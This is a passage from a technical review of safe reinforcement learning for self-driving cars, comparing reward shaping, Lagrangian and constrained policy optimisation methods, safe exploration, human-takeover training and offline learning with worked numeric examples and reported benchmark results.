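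The simpler reward in *CaRL*, based almost entirely on route completion, avoids the green-light problem because the car can collect only 100 points however long it takes. It gives the policy less guidance, and with small training batches it did worse than the shaped reward (a CARLA driving score of 21 against 34). With batches four times larger, the simpler reward scored 38 and the shaped reward 2, because the policy trained on the shaped reward got stuck not driving on many routes. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples, again with larger batches, raised the simpler reward's score from 31 to 64. More simulated experience can therefore make up for a sparse reward, at least at the crash rates found in CARLA.

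### Game-theoretic risk shaping

Hu and colleagues designed the left-turn experiment to test a more elaborate risk signal, which they call game-theoretic risk-shaped reinforcement learning (GTR2L). Several neural networks learn to predict what will happen after a proposed action, including whether it will lead to a collision. The first prediction uses only the current situation and the action, and each later one also uses the prediction before it. This is meant to approximate how drivers respond to what they expect others to do.

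The program looks a few steps ahead and calculates a risk score:

f = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty of the prediction

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. When the prediction is uncertain, the program looks fewer steps ahead, and another network shrinks the predicted distances to nearby vehicles so that the policy trains with a wider margin. Training then lowers the value of each action by f times a Lagrange multiplier. Pulling out in front of a fast car therefore loses value even if that car brakes in time.

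The table gives averages over the five training runs, for the left turn in the denser of the two traffic settings and for a longer route with intersections, a roundabout and a highway:

| Method | Crashes during training, left turn | Collision rate at the end of training, left turn | Collision rate in tests, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 110 | 8% | 24% |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 132 | 5% | 17% |
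| SMBPO (learned traffic model, penalties for predicted danger) | 48 | 5% | 19% |
| FNI-RL (learned traffic model, "fear" signal) | 50 | 3% | 12% |
| GTR2L | 53 | 2% | 5% |

The advantage is clearest on the long route. In the left turn, the differences between the best methods are within the variation between training runs. In lighter traffic, GTR2L collided in 2% of these turns, compared with 1% for plain soft actor-critic. At two consecutive intersections with traffic lights, GTR2L had the same 3% collision rate as a car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, though it completed slightly more runs.

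It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from shaping. In tests, GTR2L adds random noise to an action when the model predicts a high risk, so this check during driving also contributes. Hu and colleagues tested the method on the long route with several parts removed one at a time. The collision rate in the last 200 training episodes rose from 6% to about 11% without the layered predictions, and to about 9.5% without the adjusted distances. But they did not report results for a version without the risk score.

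These collision rates are also far above the range where the variance argument is most serious. The networks that predict risk learn from recorded collisions, and the left turn produced at least 50 in 1,000 episodes. A policy that crashed once in 10,000 turns would produce almost none, so the risk score would depend on how well the networks extrapolate from earlier driving, when crashes were more frequent.

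### What the other methods have to solve

A penalty for crashing does not prevent the crashes the policy learns from, and the rewards for many smooth turns can still outweigh the penalty for one terrible outcome. Methods such as constrained policy optimisation set a limit on crashes instead, which removes the need to choose the size of a penalty. But the program still has to estimate the crash rate, and Hu and colleagues note that the training signal from violations becomes sparse as violations disappear.

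No reward can guarantee that the car will avoid a particular dangerous action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore enforce safety with fixed rules outside the learned policy. The policy chooses only a target speed, a position on the road and whether to yield to each nearby car. Conventional software then plans a path under rules that keep the car on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars. They tested this design on a stretch of road where traffic from both sides has to cross over. The test shows that the design can run, but not how much safer it is, because they used proprietary software and didn't compare it with any other method.

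## How does constrained policy optimisation limit crashes?

Constrained policy optimisation sets a limit on harm and adjusts training until the policy meets it. Suppose a car can make the left turn in two ways. An assertive turn earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.05 collisions on average, while a cautious one earns 7 and causes 0.01. If the limit d is 0.02 collisions per turn, the assertive turn exceeds the limit and the cautious turn is at half of it.

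The best policy mixes the two. If the car takes the assertive turn with probability p, the limit requires

0.05p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.02

so p can be at most 0.25, and the average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75. In 10,000 turns, the 2,500 assertive ones cause 125 collisions and the 7,500 cautious ones cause 75. The total of 200 meets the limit exactly, although a quarter of the turns carry two and a half times the permitted risk.

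No fixed crash penalty leads reliably to this mixture. With a penalty of λ points per collision, the assertive turn is worth 10 − 0.05λ and the cautious turn 7 − 0.01λ. These are equal at λ = 75, so the assertive turn is always better below that penalty and the cautious turn above it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) reports a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot violated the safe-zone limit heavily, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

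### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts the reward and the limit into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current price, using ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a learning rate.

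Suppose that step 1 always finds the better turn for the current λ, and that α is 80. λ starts at 0, so the policy takes the assertive turn. Its cost is 0.03 above the limit, so each round raises λ by 2.4. After 32 rounds λ reaches 76.8, and the cautious turn becomes the better one. Its cost is 0.01 below the limit, so each round lowers λ by 0.8. Three cautious rounds bring λ down to 74.4, one assertive round brings it back to 76.8, and the cycle repeats.

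The first 32 rounds all break the limit. After that, one round in four is assertive, which matches the best mixture. But each round's policy is either too risky or too cautious, so a developer who keeps the last one could get either.

The method relies on strong duality, which means that at the right value of λ, the highest value of L equals the best reward that any policy can earn within the limit. In the example, L is 10 − 0.03λ for the assertive turn and 7 + 0.01λ for the cautious one. The right value is λ = 75, where the larger of the two is smallest and both equal 7.75. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that strong duality holds under mild conditions, such as finite numbers of states and actions, and that the best policy may have to randomise between a few fixed ones.

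The multiplier also measures how much the average reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. Raising d from 0.02 to 0.03 would add 75 × 0.01 = 0.75. If d were 0.005, neither turn could meet the limit, and λ would rise forever.

Rare crashes also make the multiplier λ noisy, even when the policy's true crash rate is exactly at the limit. If the limit is one crash in 10,000 turns and each batch has 1,000 turns, such a policy has no crash in most batches. Each crash-free batch lowers λ a little, and a batch with one crash raises it by nine times as much.

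### Damping the oscillations

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat adjusting the penalty weight λ as a control problem. In the ordinary update, λ is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost lower than necessary, λ falls, and the cost rises again.

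Their remedy is a controller with three terms (proportional, integral and derivative, hence PID):

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current excess J_C − d. I is the sum of past excesses and cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. Each constant K sets the strength of one term. If the cost jumps from 0.01 to 0.05 in the left turn, Δ is 0.03 and ∂ is 0.04, so the Lagrange multiplier rises at once. Both terms return to zero when the cost returns to 0.02. The derivative term also responds to a rise from 0.005 to 0.015, before the policy has broken the limit.

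Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move to targets among hazards. With the ordinary update of the penalty weight, safety violations oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. The proportional term damped most of the oscillation while keeping the reward high over a wide range of settings. A faster integral term also removed the oscillations, but the penalty weight then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

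The improvement may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. There is also no proof that the damping works for neural networks. The mathematical analysis by Stooke and colleagues covers an idealised system that changes continuously.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The proofs that Lagrangian methods converge assume that the price changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the price takes full effect. The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues call Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep every policy near the limit during training. Each update has five steps:

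1. Drive with the current policy π_k. Estimate its cost and the **advantage** of each action, meaning how much more reward (A_R) or cost (A_C) it leads to than the policy's average in the same state.
2. Look for a new policy π with the highest average A_R that satisfies two conditions:

   J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

   D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The first condition limits the new policy's forecast cost. The second limits how far its action probabilities may move from the old ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Policies within this second limit form the **trust region**. The limit is needed because the forecast uses situations that the old policy met, and a very different policy would meet others.
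3. Simplify the problem so that a computer can solve it for a network with thousands of parameters. The cost condition becomes linear: c + b·Δθ ≤ 0, where Δθ is the change in the parameters, c is J_C(π_k) − d and b is the gradient of the cost.
4. If no change inside the trust region can satisfy this condition, take a **recovery step**: ignore the reward and lower the cost as far as the trust region allows.
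5. If necessary, shrink the proposed step until estimates from the sampled driving satisfy the original conditions.

Suppose p is the only parameter in the left-turn example and the trust region lets it change by at most 0.1 per update. A policy that starts with only cautious turns moves from p = 0 to 0.1, then to 0.2, and the cost condition stops it at 0.25. A policy that starts at p = 0.8 has 0.042 expected collisions, and one update can lower this by only 0.004. CPO therefore takes five recovery steps to reach p = 0.3 and then an ordinary step to 0.25. This second policy exceeds the limit until that final step.

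Achiam and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound on each ordinary update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the permitted excess is 70 collisions per turn. If a turn ends at the first collision, it can have at most one, so the bound does not constrain it. Reducing the excess to 0.01 would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is so small that the policy would hardly change. The bound also assumes that step 2 is solved exactly, but the linear approximation and limited samples prevent this.

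CPO did much better in the experiments than this bound requires. With a point robot, it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit, while a method with a learned multiplier often overshot or undershot. With a four-legged robot, the multiplier method approximately met the limit until the robot learned to run, when the cost spiked. Achiam and colleagues also built in a margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

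Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simpler Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO. CPO also requires a lot of computation, because it needs information about how every parameter affects the action probabilities. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) avoids this by first finding the best policy without regard to the network and then fitting the network to it, and reports better performance than CPO.

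*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen et al., 2020) describes an early driving application that combines a trust region with a learned estimate of risk. The method trains separate networks for the policy, value and risk, and several learners explore different situations in parallel. Wen and colleagues tested it on two simulated driving tasks.

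### A penalty that starts at the limit, and a switch

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to a fixed penalty but apply it only to cost above the limit. In simplified form, their method (P3O) maximises

J_R(π) − κ × max(0, J_C(π) − d)

where κ is the penalty factor. In the left turn, each additional 1% of assertive turns adds 0.03 to the reward and 0.0004 to the expected collisions. Below p = 0.25 the collisions carry no penalty, so p rises. Above it, a κ of 100 subtracts 0.04 for each additional 1%, more than the reward it adds, so the best policy is exactly the 25% mixture.

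The designer therefore doesn't have to find the exact value of 75 and can use any κ above it. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that the penalised problem has the same best policies as the constrained one if κ is at least the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier. In this example κ has to be strictly larger, because at 75 every mixture with p of 0.25 or more scores the same. An unnecessarily large κ also has a drawback, because the worst-case error from using old driving data grows in proportion to κ.

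P3O needs no recovery step and can start from any policy. But Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the policy gains nothing from staying clear of the limit until it has broken it, which makes training unstable near the limit. They replace the penalty's sharp corner with a smooth curve that gives a small bonus for staying below the limit. If this curve acted directly on the expected collisions, with a penalty factor of 100 and a maximum bonus of 0.01 before multiplying by that factor, the best policy would take the assertive turn in about 18% of cases instead of 25%, giving up some reward for a safety margin.

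Each update in *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) targets either the cost or the reward, without a multiplier or penalty. If the measured cost exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, the next update lowers the cost. Otherwise it raises the reward. With steps of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.001, p in the left turn would climb to 0.3 and then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Main assumptions |
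|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Training converges to the best policy within the limit | Some policy meets the limit; strong duality holds; λ changes slowly |
| PID Lagrangian | Less oscillation on the way to the same solution | An idealised, continuous version of training |
| CPO | No ordinary update exceeds the limit by more than a known amount | An exact solution of each update |
| P3O | The penalised problem has the same best policies as the constrained one | A large enough κ; training finds the best policy |
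| CRPO | The lost reward and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates | In the basic proof, a problem small enough to store a separate choice for each state |

None of these results guarantees that a particular turn will be safe, because every one of them concerns an average cost.

### Limits on each episode, each state or the next half second

An average can improve while the worst episodes get worse. *Saute RL* measured the cost per episode during training on Car Goal, a task in which a simulated robot car drives to a target:

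| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method reduced the average cost by almost a third, but its 99th-percentile cost was higher than without a constraint. Sauté includes the remaining cost budget in the state, so the policy can drive more carefully as the budget runs out. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have had an average cost of about 22 or more.

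Other methods, such as Feasible Actor-Critic, set a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, so a collision risk can weigh more at a busy crossing than on an empty road. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead combines a limit on the expected cost with a check of the next five time steps. A network learns to output a positive number if any of the five steps is unsafe and zero or less otherwise. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier.

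They trained policies on 20 random MetaDrive maps and tested them on 20 new ones. The cost is 1 for each collision or departure from the lane:

| Method | Success rate | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian (trust region) | 27% | 1.6 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.3 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.3 |

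An ordinary Lagrangian method cut the cost of PPO by more than 80%, but the car reached its destination less often. Adding the short-term check improved both measures. In separate tests with 50 runs per scene, the new method succeeded in every run on a ramp, in a sharp left turn and at an intersection, and in 94% of runs at a roundabout. At the roundabout and the intersection, a method with a fixed penalty for each unsafe state had a lower cost than the new method but succeeded less often. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian in these tests is less certain because its reported cost is exactly 1.82 in three of the four scenes, which may be a copying error.

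Five MetaDrive steps last about half a second. At the maximum speed of 80 km/h, the car travels about 11 metres in that time, much less than its braking distance, so the short-term check cannot replace the long-term one. The short-term check also only discourages unsafe actions during training rather than blocking them, and the trained policy still averaged more than one unsafe event per episode.

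Defining an unsafe state is also difficult. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise cost functions that depend only on present positions and speeds, because these assign the same cost to a neighbouring car that will go straight as to one about to turn across the ego vehicle's path. Their system predicts how the scene will develop and adjusts the constraints accordingly. It also switches between a long-term policy for ordinary traffic and a short-term policy for emergencies. The paper reports a higher success rate than existing methods.

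### Five constrained methods on recorded traffic

The broadest comparison on real road layouts is in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025), which tests CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, a trust-region version of PID (TRPO-PID), CRPO and P3O. Keswani and Bhattacharyya took 5,000 training and 1,000 validation scenarios from each of two sources, the Waymo dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan, and ran them in MetaDrive with other road users that react to the ego vehicle.

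The policy received distances measured by a simulated laser, the car's motion and ten points along the route, and controlled steering and acceleration. It earned reward for progress and for reaching the destination, and lost reward for straying from the lane centre or the route's direction. Colliding or leaving the road added 2 to the cost. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each policy for 3.84 million steps and repeated the training with four random seeds.

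They also tested each method with a steps-to-cost predictor, a second network that learns from the car's own driving how many steps remain until the next unsafe event. It divides the next 60 steps (about six seconds) into 30 two-step intervals and outputs a probability for each. The policy receives these probabilities as an explicit warning along with its usual observations, while the constraint stays the same.

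In each cell of this table, the first number is the result without the predictor and the second is the result with it:

| Method | Waymo, cost | Waymo, success | nuPlan, cost | nuPlan, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
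| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
| Replayed human driving | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |

Without the predictor, the policies had costs of 1.15 to 2.61 on Waymo data, about 7 to 16 times the cost of the replayed human driving. A cost of 2 means an average of one unsafe event per scenario. CPO succeeded in 88% of the Waymo scenarios and left the road in 16%, so at least 4% of its runs counted as successes even though the car left the road. The study has no unconstrained policy for comparison, so its results do not show how much the constraints helped.

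The best method depends on the dataset. CRPO had the highest cost on Waymo data but the lowest on nuPlan, where it also succeeded most often. TRPO-PID had the lowest cost on Waymo data, but it failed to reach the destination in a third of the scenarios.

The predictor also had mixed effects. It lowered the cost of four methods on Waymo data and three on nuPlan, but more than doubled the cost of TRPO-PID and CRPO on nuPlan. Only P3O improved in both cost and success on both datasets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the predictor made CPO too cautious, but on Waymo data CPO also left the road more often with the predictor (21%) than without it (16%).

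The costs vary widely between scenarios. CPO's cost averages 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.38, and CRPO's averages 2.61 with a standard deviation of 9.13. Over 1,000 scenarios, the standard errors are about 0.2 and 0.3, so the gap between these two methods could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for TRPO-PID's lower cost.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report statistically significant changes with effect sizes of up to 0.86, and count anything above 0.5 as large. A rise in success rate from 81% to 90% can give an effect that large only if the calculation leaves out the many scenarios with unchanged results. The tests also compare results scenario by scenario, so they don't establish that the predictor would help again after retraining.

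### The same policies on the other dataset

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested each policy on the dataset it had not trained on, with no further training. These are the costs without the predictor, with success rates in brackets:

| Method | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on nuPlan | nuPlan test, trained on nuPlan | nuPlan test, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 (88%) | 2.12 (76%) | 3.26 (79%) | 2.13 (79%) |
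| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 (81%) | 3.49 (75%) | 1.57 (72%) | 2.85 (65%) |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 (67%) | 2.95 (42%) | 2.49 (52%) | 9.70 (56%) |
| CRPO | 2.61 (82%) | 7.61 (90%) | 1.56 (92%) | 2.50 (75%) |
| P3O | 1.96 (89%) | 2.22 (74%) | 3.24 (78%) | 3.23 (75%) |

A policy that learned to respect the limit on one dataset did not reliably respect it on the other. TRPO-PID trained on Waymo data had the lowest cost of all on Waymo but by far the highest on nuPlan. CRPO trained on nuPlan succeeded in 90% of the Waymo scenarios, more than CRPO trained on Waymo data, but its cost was almost three times as high. CPO, by contrast, had a lower cost on nuPlan when trained on Waymo data than when trained on nuPlan.

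Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that policies trained on Waymo data transfer better, probably because that data is more varied. Its scenarios average 85 vehicles and 130 metres of route, compared with 52 vehicles and 90 metres in nuPlan. The rate of leaving the road, averaged over the five methods, supports this conclusion. Training on nuPlan instead of Waymo raises the rate from 21% to 32% on the Waymo test, while training on Waymo instead of nuPlan lowers it from 20% to 15% on the nuPlan test. The average cost does not support the conclusion, because it rises by about 1.7 in both cases.

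The predictor lowered the cost for four of the five methods when they were trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, but for only two in the other direction. It raised P3O's success rate from 74% to 92% when the method was trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo, but reduced it from 75% to 56% when the datasets were swapped.

The predictor helped more consistently when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the laser distances in 500 Waymo scenarios. Without the predictor, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, but adding it kept the cost below 3 at every level tested. This is a mild test, though, because the policy can partly average out independent errors across many distance readings, which it cannot do when the sensors miss a vehicle completely.

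## How can a car learn by trial and error without crashing?

The constrained methods keep the average number of collisions below a limit, but they estimate that number from collisions that happen during training. Training this way on a road would be reckless, because ordinary exploration randomly varies the car's actions regardless of traffic. Suppose a car waiting to turn left makes ten decisions a second and picks "go" at random in 1% of them. Its chance of waiting ten seconds without pulling out is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

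Without random actions, a car that avoids short gaps can only guess how dangerous they are, and no experience corrects the guess. The knowledge of where danger begins then has to come from a model that predicts the traffic, a human supervisor, a limited number of the car's own mistakes, or recordings of other drivers' mistakes.

### Exploring only what a prediction allows

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, let a car explore freely among the actions that a prediction model accepts. Their test scene is a turn at an intersection without signals, simulated in SUMO. The car can wait or go with one of three accelerations, and every 0.2 seconds a check narrows this choice:

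1. Predict where each traffic vehicle will be, assuming that it keeps its present speed.
2. Put a margin around each predicted position. It starts at 2 metres for detection errors and grows with the time ahead, along a curve fitted to past prediction errors.
3. Predict the ego vehicle's own path for each acceleration.
4. Remove every acceleration for which the two regions overlap before the turn is complete. If none is left, wait.

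The policy chooses among the remaining actions, so its reward needs no collision penalty. One version of the reward gives 1 point for completing the turn and subtracts 0.1 for every step in which another vehicle has to brake. Another gives more the further the car stays from the nearest vehicle.

Isele and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 simulated trials and recorded no collisions. In the version that rewards distance, the car often passed within 10 metres of another vehicle at first, but rarely did so after about 7,000 trials. It also ran out of time more often. The learned policies still did much better than a fixed rule with a wider margin, because they waited a little longer in sparse traffic and took the first opportunity in dense traffic.

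The policy therefore learned to choose only among actions that the prediction model classed as safe. If the model wrongly classes a gap as unsafe, the car never enters it, so the policy cannot learn that the gap was safe.

The safety depends on other drivers behaving like those in the data and not trying to cause a collision. Isele and colleagues give an example in which the error in a vehicle's predicted position has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The driver's choices contribute a standard deviation of 4 metres and random noise contributes 3 metres (4² + 3² = 5²). The margin is 15 metres, and they assume that the driver will also move 8 metres out of the way. The noise would then have to reach 23 metres, 7.7 times its standard deviation, to use up the margin. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its average, the chance of this is no more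 than 1/(2 × 7.7²), or about 0.8% per vehicle, if errors in both directions are equally likely.

With ten vehicles nearby, the bound is 8%, so the proof guarantees much less than the record of zero collisions suggests. That record comes from traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model with some random imperfections, and such traffic fits the assumption of cooperative drivers well.

### A human who takes over

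A human supervisor can recognise dangers that a simple prediction model misses. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, a training method built around this ability. A person watches the car drive in the MetaDrive simulator, with their hands on a steering wheel, and takes over when they see danger coming. The program receives no reward or cost signal from the simulator.

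At each step of a takeover, the program raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the car proposed. It then passes these values back to earlier situations, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with rewards. The program also applies a penalty at the first step of each takeover, which is zero if the car's action points in the same direction as the human's and rises to 2 if it points in the opposite direction.

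Without this cost, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, because the human's rescue there had a high value. With a flat cost of 1 for every takeover, the car learned not to move, a failure that a large crash penalty can also cause. Li, Peng and Zhou suggest that people often intervene a moment late, so a flat cost sometimes punishes an action that was already correct. Both variants failed every test drive, though each was trained only once.

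The full method had far fewer unsafe events in training than methods without a supervisor:

| Method | Training steps | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events per 1,000 steps | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Soft actor-critic with a crash penalty | 1 million | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |
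| CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 21% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% |

HACO had about 92 times fewer unsafe events than soft actor-critic with a crash penalty, but it also trained for 33 times fewer steps. The difference per step is less than threefold, so most of the gain comes from learning in fewer steps. Even with a human watching, HACO had 30 unsafe events in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds. The scenes were harder than ordinary roads, with traffic cones and other obstacles in the way, and even an expert driving alone averaged 0.16 unsafe events per episode.

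The method depends on a supervisor who stays alert and notices danger in time. This is demanding work, as the human controlled the car in 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes a successor that reduces this work, with a takeover rate of 0.2 after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.3 for HACO. The supervisor's habits also shape the policy. People usually intervened by slowing the car down, and the resulting HACO policy drove slowly and yielded often.

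### Exploring within a cost budget

COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning), described in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), needs no supervisor. It lets the car try actions that might earn more reward, but uses the car's own cost estimates to limit how far it departs from its current policy.

Suppose the cost limit is 0.02, the planned acceleration has an expected cost of 0.014, and each additional metre per second squared would add 0.03. That leaves 0.006, so the car may exceed the planned acceleration by up to 0.2 metres per second squared. If the expected cost is already above the limit, the method looks for a change that lowers the cost without lowering the reward. Policy updates use a deliberately high cost estimate because ordinary training tends to underestimate cost.

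Li, Kooij and Spaan tested COX-Q in the simulator SMARTS, with 512,000 training steps (about 36 hours of simulated driving) in each of three busy scenes. They compared it with ORAC, which also explores optimistically but does not limit the cost of exploring, and CAL, which uses pessimistic cost estimates without optimistic exploration. Each test had 2,000 episodes:

| Scene | Unsafe events in training: COX-Q | ORAC | CAL | Collisions in tests: COX-Q | ORAC | CAL |
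|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,665 | 3,215 | 1,544 | 99 | 97 | 186 |
| Intersection | 1,123 | 3,589 | 739 | 12 | 18 | 23 |
| T-junction | 1,794 | 3,837 | 1,675 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The cost budget cut unsafe events during training by 48% to 69% compared with ORAC. CAL had even fewer, but its finished policies collided more often in all three scenes, which fits the idea that a learner needs some experience of danger. The evidence is limited because each method trained only once per scene.

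Even at the intersection, COX-Q had an unsafe event about every two minutes. Li, Kooij and Spaan deliberately set a cost limit so strict that the car exceeded it throughout training, to put the method under pressure. The driving experiment therefore shows that COX-Q reduces crashes during exploration, but not that it can keep them below a limit. It did keep the cost near the cost limit for simulated walking robots that had to obey a speed limit, especially later in training.

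The method assumes accurate cost estimates. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that it cannot control the cost of exploring while those estimates are poor, especially early in training. This is a serious weakness on a road, because the car would have to go through unsafe events to learn what is dangerous before the protection worked.

### Learning from recordings

**Offline reinforcement learning** trains on a fixed set of recorded driving, so the car does not explore. However, it can misjudge actions that are missing from the recordings. If a network overestimates the value of pulling into a two-second gap, a car that explores will try it, crash and correct the estimate. With offline learning, the error may go uncorrected until the finished policy tries the manoeuvre.

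Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiDrive*, try to prevent this by keeping the policy close to recorded actions. A diffusion model first learns which actions the data contain for each situation. Further training makes it favour recorded actions that turned out better than average. While driving, the model proposes 32 actions, several value networks rate them, and the car takes the one with the highest average rating.

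The dataset contains 1.1 million steps in CARLA's Town03, 80% from expert policies and 20% from policies that explored at random. Training on this data caused no collisions, but the random driving used to collect it almost certainly did. The dataset's description does not include a collision count.

Those mistakes may be useful. In the HACO experiments, conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, learned from an hour of nearly faultless human driving and succeeded in only 11% of test drives. With the DiDrive data, it succeeded in 74% of drives in the densest traffic. But the DiDrive dataset was also about 30 times larger, and the simulators and definitions of success differ.

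DiDrive succeeded in 85 of 100 episodes with 60 other vehicles, compared with 77 for the best alternative, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Removing the components that steer it towards good recorded actions and stabilise training lowered its success rate to 44%, which is much stronger evidence that they help. In Town05, which was not in the training data, DiDrive succeeded in 81% of episodes.

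An episode counts as a success if the car neither collides nor leaves the road within 1,000 steps, so a car could succeed by standing still. DiDrive did not win by standing still, since it drove an average of 254 metres in the densest traffic, farther than any other method. But it still crashed or left the road in 15% of episodes. Its safety depends on whether the recordings cover the situations the car will meet.

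### From a private road to production cars

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the Renault Twizy experiment mentioned earlier as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. The car used a single camera and earned reward for its forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres in total, the car followed the 250-metre private road without help.

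Every training episode ended early, but low speed and an almost empty road kept the danger small. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could stop and discard the episode. Kendall and colleagues also predicted that the training signal would weaken as the car improved and takeovers became rarer, just as it does when crashes are rare.

Another way to reduce the danger is to use a miniature car. Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020) trained one on small tracks in *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving the track counted as failure, and the car learned to drive in less than five minutes.

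In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human takeovers to train a car on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. As in HACO, the program learned to prefer the human's action to the one it replaced. The car drove almost at random at first and needed frequent takeovers. The takeover rate fell, rose at about 50,000 steps when the traffic became more complex, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps, or 2.2 hours at ten actions a second, the car could complete its route unaided. It also drove a second route that included a busy intersection.

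Li, Wang and colleagues report the takeover rate but not the number of collisions or near misses. Unlike the Twizy experiment, this one put people at risk who had not agreed to take part, and their safety depended on how quickly the driver reacted.

The largest example uses takeovers from production cars but no reinforcement learning. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often intervene late or without need, so copying them can teach the car to react late or abandon a good plan. Ren and colleagues therefore shifted the human corrections up to 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations of the car's own plans, and trained a network to rate these candidates. The car learned to imitate those that scored clearly higher than what had happened in the seconds before a takeover.

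In 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other recordings, the success rate rose from 71% to 82%. Copying the recorded driving directly achieved 75%. In unprotected left turns, the success rate rose from 43% to 72%, but the test included only about 47 of them. Ren and colleagues tested the updated system only in log replay, not on the road.

### Is simulation enough?

If a car can crash a million times in a simulator without hurting anyone, restricting its exploration may seem pointless. Most of these experiments give that objection some force:

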